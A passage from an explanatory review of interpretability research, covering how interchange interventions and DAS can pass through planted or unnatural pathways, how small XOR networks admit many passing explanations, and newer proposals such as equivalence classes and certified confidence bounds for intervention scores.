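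In-range pathways are the test that matters most, and clamping mostly failed it, scoring between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Local projection scored 0.73 to 0.85 on both Pythia models and 0.85 on Qwen's verb task, but it was close to chance on the pronoun task in Qwen (0.48) and GPT-2 (0.57).

### DAS finds the planted route

Liu and Chen also trained DAS on the models with planted pathways. On the pronoun task, 81–100% of its successes were pathway-dominated in every model, for all three kinds of pathway that push single neurons outside their range. GPT-2 had its own working mechanism for choosing the pronoun, but DAS still got around 90% or more of its successes mainly through the planted one. High interchange accuracy was therefore no evidence about the natural mechanism.

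The share was much lower for in-range pathways, at 6–25%. The share also depended on the task. On the verb task, it was at most 7% in GPT-2 for the three easier kinds, but 47–76% in Qwen. Liu and Chen made these pathways easy to trigger, and designed half of the units to support an answer where possible. The figures show how readily DAS uses a convenient shortcut, but not how often trained models contain one.

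Liu and Chen barred DAS from the 32 directions in which activations varied most and from the direction it had found in the unmodified model. On the pronoun task, DAS still succeeded on 8–26% of examples with the three easier kinds of pathway, and 76–100% of those successes were pathway-dominated.

In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers largely prevented this in the unrestricted search. The share of successes that relied mainly on the planted units fell from almost 100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not prevent it in the restricted search, which succeeded less often on the pronoun task, but at least 92% of whose remaining successes still relied mainly on the planted units.

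### The same check on unmodified models

To test whether ordinary interventions on ordinary models depend on such pathways, Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to roughly 50,000 successful interventions on unmodified models, adding the indirect object task for three of the four models. They flagged an intervention if its HPC was above 1, meaning clamping removed more than a typical natural margin.

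For full patches, average differences and DAS, the flagged share was at most 0.8% in every model and task, and zero in Qwen. The evidence is weaker for pronouns in Qwen, because interventions at the subject rarely changed the answer.

They then repeated the restricted search, barring the original DAS direction and only the one or four directions of greatest variation. The search succeeded much more often than with 32 barred.

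| Unmodified model and task | Directions of greatest variation barred | Success rate | Successes | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, pronouns | 1 | 30.4% | 780 | 0 |
| Pythia-6.9B, verbs | 1 | 32.7% | 841 | 0 |
| Pythia-6.9B, indirect object | 1 | 23.8% | 611 | 0 |
| GPT-2, indirect object | 4 | 12.3% | 210 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pronouns | 1 | 2.8% | 71 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, verbs | 1 | 6.0% | 154 | 49 |
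| Qwen2.5-7B, indirect object | 1 | 8.0% | 206 | 0 |

None of the 2,232 successes in Pythia-6.9B was flagged. When DAS succeeds without its preferred direction, the model may be spreading the real signal over many directions, so the success need not be an illusion. Such a spread would support Wu and colleagues' view that useful directions are often more varied than one expects.

The exception is Qwen, where about 30% of the restricted successes on the verb task were flagged, whether Liu and Chen barred one direction or four. The search rarely succeeded, so these cases make up only about 2% of its attempts. They all occurred at the last token, in layer 20 of 28. Full patches and average differences at the same place produced no flagged cases, and ordinary DAS produced two in 808 successes. The flagged interventions pushed normally active neurons out of their usual range rather than activating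 normally inactive ones.

Liu and Chen call these candidates because no one planted a pathway in the unmodified model, so there is no exact label to check them against. Clamping is also an intervention, and later components may react to it as they do to an ablation. The natural ranges come from a narrow set of sentence templates, so a neuron value that never occurs on these sentences might be common in other text. The intervention would then be using a mechanism that is ordinary for Qwen but unusual for this task.

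The negative results have limits too. Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to the models with planted pathways, where they knew which successes came from the wrong mechanism. It caught 80–94% of those successes for the three easier kinds of pathway, but at most 2.6% for in-range pathways. The near-zero rates in GPT-2 and Pythia are therefore good evidence that standard interventions on these tasks rarely depend on single MLP neurons outside their range, but they provide almost no evidence about unusual combinations of ordinary values. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, and only every second later MLP in the two largest models, so it can miss pathways through attention or at other tokens.

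Clamping would probably miss the original illusion as well. The patch makes GPT-2's layer-8 MLP write a position signal it doesn't normally supply. The Name Movers then respond to that signal much as they would if the S-Inhibition heads had written it. Every later neuron could stay within its natural range, in which case clamping would change nothing, even though the signal came from the wrong component.

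## Small networks with many passing explanations

Liu and Chen could tell which interventions used the wrong mechanism because they had planted the pathways themselves. Researchers can also get exact answers when a network is small enough that they can list and test every candidate explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with networks trained to compute logic gates, to find out whether the usual tests would leave only one explanation.

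The main example is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 (OR) and that they are not both 1 (NAND), then combine the results with AND. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. Explaining the network means saying which gates it computes along the way and which neurons compute them.

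### Every circuit that computes XOR

Some researchers find a circuit first and then work out what its parts do, as Wang and colleagues did in GPT-2 small. To test this strategy, Méloux and colleagues listed every subnetwork that connects the inputs to the output and ran each one with the rest of the network deleted. A circuit passed if it gave the right answer on all the test data. In one trained network, 85 circuits passed.

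They then interpreted each circuit by assigning a logic gate to every neuron. An assignment passes if some cut-off separates the neuron's activations where the gate should output 0 from those where it should output 1, given the gates already assigned to the neurons that feed it. On average, about 536 complete interpretations passed for each circuit, or 45,543 in total.

The network doesn't necessarily contain 85 separate mechanisms. If a circuit passes the test, adding a connection too weak to change any answer produces another passing circuit, and the test doesn't filter out these near-copies.

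### Matching an algorithm to the network

Other researchers start with an algorithm and search the network for its variables, as in DAS. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory behind this strategy. It requires a high-level algorithm and a map that gives each of the algorithm's variables its own group of neurons. The map translates each group's activations into a value for its variable, and it may leave some neurons out.

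Suppose a researcher makes an intervention $i$ on the network. Let $L_i$ be the network's resulting state, $\tau$ the translation from network states to algorithm states, and $\omega(i)$ the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, which leaves the algorithm in state $H_{\omega(i)}$. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

$$\tau(L_i) = H_{\omega(i)}$$

for every intervention that has a counterpart in the algorithm. Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm.

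One algorithm for XOR computes NAND and OR and outputs 1 only if both are 1. On the input (1, 1), NAND is 0 and OR is 1, and on (0, 0), NAND is 1 and OR is 0, so the algorithm outputs 0 on both. If the researcher runs (1, 1) but takes NAND from (0, 0), both variables are 1 and the output becomes 1. The network should also output 1 when the researcher makes the same swap in the neurons assigned to NAND. This is a strict test because neither input gives that output by itself.

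Interchange accuracy is a weaker test than the full definition because it compares only the final outputs. But XOR has only four inputs, so researchers can try all 16 ways to choose the two runs for a swap. Méloux and colleagues tested two XOR algorithms on the same network, searching over groups of neurons and ways of translating their activations. After filtering out redundant versions, they found 159 maps with perfect interchange accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

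### Two pathways or two descriptions

A network may contain several pathways that can each produce the behaviour, or researchers may have several descriptions of one pathway. Méloux and colleagues count both as conflicting explanations, although the descriptions may differ only in notation. Their detailed results for another XOR network of the same size contain examples of both.

In that network, one algorithm that passed computes NAND and OR, and outputs 1 if both are 1. Another computes AND and NOR, and outputs 1 if both are 0. AND is the opposite of NAND, and NOR is the opposite of OR, so the second algorithm is the first with the labels 0 and 1 exchanged for both intermediate values. The two use the same neurons and predict the same output after every swap, so no experiment on those neurons could distinguish them.

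The first algorithm passed with OR at either the first or the third neuron of the first hidden layer. Swapping either neuron changes the output as the algorithm predicts, so a researcher who reported only one would have missed another place from which the network's output can be controlled.

The researchers also list 24 interpretations of a single circuit in this network. In some, a certain first-layer neuron computes NAND, with a cut-off of −0.003, while in others it computes NOR, with a cut-off of 0.321. Its activation must therefore be highest for (0, 0), lower when one input is 1, and lowest for (1, 1). The neuron seems to track how many inputs are 1, and it gets two labels because the interpretations describe its three levels with a two-valued variable. A three-valued variable would remove this ambiguity.

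Four of the 24 interpretations are the same for every hidden neuron and differ only in the gate they assign to the output. In all four, one of the two neurons in the circuit's second hidden layer, P, is 1 when the inputs are equal, and the other, Q, is 1 when they differ.

| Gate assigned to the output | P = 1, Q = 0 | P = 0, Q = 1 | P = 0, Q = 0 | P = 1, Q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not P | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
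| Q | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| P implies Q | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q and not P | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary inputs produce only the first two combinations, for which all four gates give the same output. But the output doesn't depend on Q if the gate is "not P", or on P if the gate is "Q". The interpretation test can't distinguish the gates because it uses only activations from ordinary inputs. Swapping P without Q would produce the last two combinations, and the network's outputs for those should rule out all but one of the four gates.

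Grant and colleagues' work shows a limitation of that experiment. The last two combinations never occur naturally, so the network's response to them shows how it *would* combine P and Q. On ordinary inputs, the two neurons always indicate the same answer, and there may be no further fact about which one the network "really" uses.

### Larger networks

Larger networks had far more passing explanations. Méloux and colleagues varied the width of the hidden layers from two to five neurons. Among networks with at least one passing explanation, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one passing map. The circuit counts are underestimates because the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

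Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. This fits the idea that spare capacity in a network allows more explanations. Networks with random weights that happened to compute a gate also had several explanations, so training isn't the source of the problem.

They also trained a network on a less artificial task, distinguishing handwritten 0s from 1s. The first part of the network is too large to search exhaustively, but they had given the last part layers of only three neurons, and there they found 3,209 circuits that preserved the network's answers. Attaching the intact first part to any of these gives a circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least 3,209 circuits that preserve its answers.

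Language models might have fewer passing explanations than small networks, because they have to use the same components for many tasks. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. A result from GPT-2 small gives some reason to doubt that it will, since a circuit with half as many attention heads as the original scored about as well on faithfulness.

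### When the map does the computing

In the XOR experiments, the map could only choose neurons and divide up their activations. DAS can also rotate the activations first. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't restrict the map to these operations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) let the map apply any reversible function to a layer's activations before the swap and the inverse afterwards.

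They proved that, with such maps, any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The theorem covers swaps of values that come from actual runs, and it has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an infinite one. This is true of text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- From every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
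- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second holds with probability 1 for transformers with random initial weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, but other researchers have found it usually holds in practice.

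XOR shows how the proof works. Each input has its own activation, so the map can turn each activation into several coordinates that each identify the input completely. We call one coordinate "NAND" and another "OR". Each can be translated into the right value because the input determines the values of both gates.

Suppose we now swap the "NAND" coordinate from (0, 0) into a run on (1, 1). No input produces the resulting combination of coordinates, so we can define the inverse map to send it to any unused activation. The algorithm outputs 1 for this swap, so we choose an activation from which the network also outputs 1. We do the same for every other combination, matching the algorithm's output each time. There are always enough unused activations, because the combinations can be put in a list, whereas the possible activations are too numerous to list.

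The network then gives the predicted answer after every swap. But we combined NAND with OR when we built the map, and the network only turned the chosen activation into an output. We could have built an equally perfect map for a different XOR algorithm, using the same network. A rotation is much less flexible, because it applies one rule to all activations, so we can't choose the destination for each combination separately.

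### Untrained language models that pass

The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of different complexity. Their non-linear maps were small neural networks in which every step can be reversed.

One experiment used the indirect object task and Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm chooses the name using a single intermediate variable, which records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a sufficiently complex map, interchange accuracy was perfect or nearly perfect in models of every size before training, when their weights were random. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but its interchange accuracy with an eight-layer map was almost perfect throughout training.

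These untrained models fall outside the theorem because they don't solve the task. They can still pass because the score counts only runs with a swap. Without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel out, and the model gives its usual wrong answer. A swap creates a new combination of coordinates, which the inverse can turn into an activation that makes a random network output the right name. Requiring the model to do the task without intervention would rule out these cases, but not a trained model that solves the task by some other algorithm.

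One finding about where a network stores its variables also held only with linear maps. The network compared two pairs of objects, as in the original DAS experiments. With linear maps, the algorithm that checks each pair separately fitted the early layers much better than the third layer, but with non-linear maps it fitted all of these layers almost perfectly.

The maps did poorly with another algorithm for the same task, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step. No map scored much above 50%, even on its own training data of 1.28 million examples. When the researchers cut the training data to 1,000 examples, the non-linear map scored above 99% on them, apparently because it could memorise that many examples but not the full set.

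### Simpler maps and new cases

The obvious response is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. Linear maps gave much more sensible results in the indirect object experiment, where their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability and came close to perfect only after full training. But allowing only linear maps is justified only if the model stores the relevant variable linearly, and models seem to store some things, such as days of the week, along curves. Sutter and colleagues say they know of no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy, a problem they call the non-linear representation dilemma.

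Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that they can contribute some of the computation. Makelov and colleagues found their illusory directions with linear maps, including one in an MLP with random weights. Méloux and colleagues report that preferring simpler, sparser circuits also did not single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a different explanation.

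Reporting accuracy for a range of maps would be more informative than choosing one. Early in the 410-million-parameter model's training, only larger maps worked, but eventually maps with one or two layers were good enough. When a simpler map is enough, the map contributes less to the result, so there is more reason to credit the model.

A second reply is to test the map on cases that it could not have memorised. The map in the proof is in effect an enormous table, with no guarantee for inputs outside it. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map with one set of names and tested it with another, its accuracy was low, probably because it had learned which activations produce particular names. The same kind of map had passed a held-out test made of new sentences with familiar names, so a held-out test also has to vary whatever the map might have memorised.

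All four XOR inputs are already in use, so there are no new ones to test, but new interventions can still distinguish between explanations, as they do for the four gates that agree on every ordinary combination of P and Q. Language models allow both kinds of test. If a map passes with new names, new sentence structures and swaps of several variables together, it is much less likely that the map itself is supplying the answers.

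### Accepting a class of explanations

Some researchers would stop requiring a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different basic quantities but make identical predictions. They suggest that if an explanation predicts what the network will do and helps people control it, the existence of other explanations may not matter.

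*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) formalizes this attitude by defining two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. The two XOR algorithms that differ only by exchanging 0 and 1 would correctly count as the same interpretation.

Nobody can list every implementation, so the test they propose, Congruity, uses samples. Given two models, it makes variants of each by changing components that don't affect the behaviour. It then asks whether a model's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other model, where "close" means that a linear transformation can turn one set into the other. Each round makes this comparison once for each model. If $s$ is the number of times the variant is closer, over $n$ rounds, then

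$$\text{Congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If the models are indistinguishable, the variant should be closer about half the time, so $s$ is about $n$ and the score is 1. If the variant is always closer, $s$ is $2n$ and the score is 0.

They first tried this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms as transformers, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates, and made 100 variants of each with different weights and layouts. Pairs that shared an algorithm scored high. Different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 with each other on average, but only 0.01 with the duplicate-finding ones.

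On the indirect object task, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 across the two families, compared with averages of 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. The result is weaker evidence than that from the first experiment, because models in the same family also share training data and design, either of which could make their activations similar.

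Equivalence classes don't fully remove the earlier difficulties. Sun and Toneva point out that if any map is allowed, every circuit implements every interpretation and the classes become useless, so researchers still have to decide which maps to allow. To make variants of the language models, Sun and Toneva also had to know which components lie outside the circuit. If many circuits pass, as in the XOR networks, each would allow a different set of changes. We can also infer from a high score that two models probably work in the same way, but not how they work.

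### A more certain score

An explanation may also pass by chance because of which examples the researcher tested. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses this with confidence intervals for intervention experiments. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim is about. The true score is the average over that population, and the experiment estimates it from a sample.

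For any score between 0 and 1, a standard bound gives the number of tests needed to estimate it to within $\varepsilon$, with a probability of error of at most $\delta$:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

An estimate within 0.05 at 95% confidence takes 738 tests, provided the researcher fixes that number in advance. In practice, people look at the results as they arrive and stop when they are satisfied, which makes ordinary confidence intervals too optimistic. Asiaee's method gives intervals that stay valid however often the researcher looks. A version that adapts to how much the scores vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in these experiments.

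The method also lets a researcher concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. If the researcher chooses a swap twice as often as it occurs in the stated population, each result from that swap counts half as much, so the average still describes that population.

An agreement figure can be misleading if a paper doesn't state the population of swaps it was measured on. Asiaee removed half of the 512 neurons in one layer of an image classifier and compared the result with the original under random swaps. The two agreed 99% of the time when each remaining neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

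Several circuits can pass the same test, even when we are confident of each one's score. Asiaee tested five circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task by restoring their heads in a corrupted run. All five recovered between 95.9% and 97.2% of the clean logit difference on average, and each needed fewer than 120 tests to certify a score of at least 90%. The calculation counts any recovery above 100% as 100%, so it doesn't show when a circuit overshoots.

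In the XOR networks, all 16 pairs of runs were tested, so interchange accuracy has no sampling error, yet 159 maps still scored 100%. Asiaee acknowledges that the method solves the problem of estimating the score but leaves open whether the score identifies the right causal structure. Choosing between the 3-head and 13-head circuits would require an experiment in which they should behave differently, such as Wang and colleagues' completeness test.
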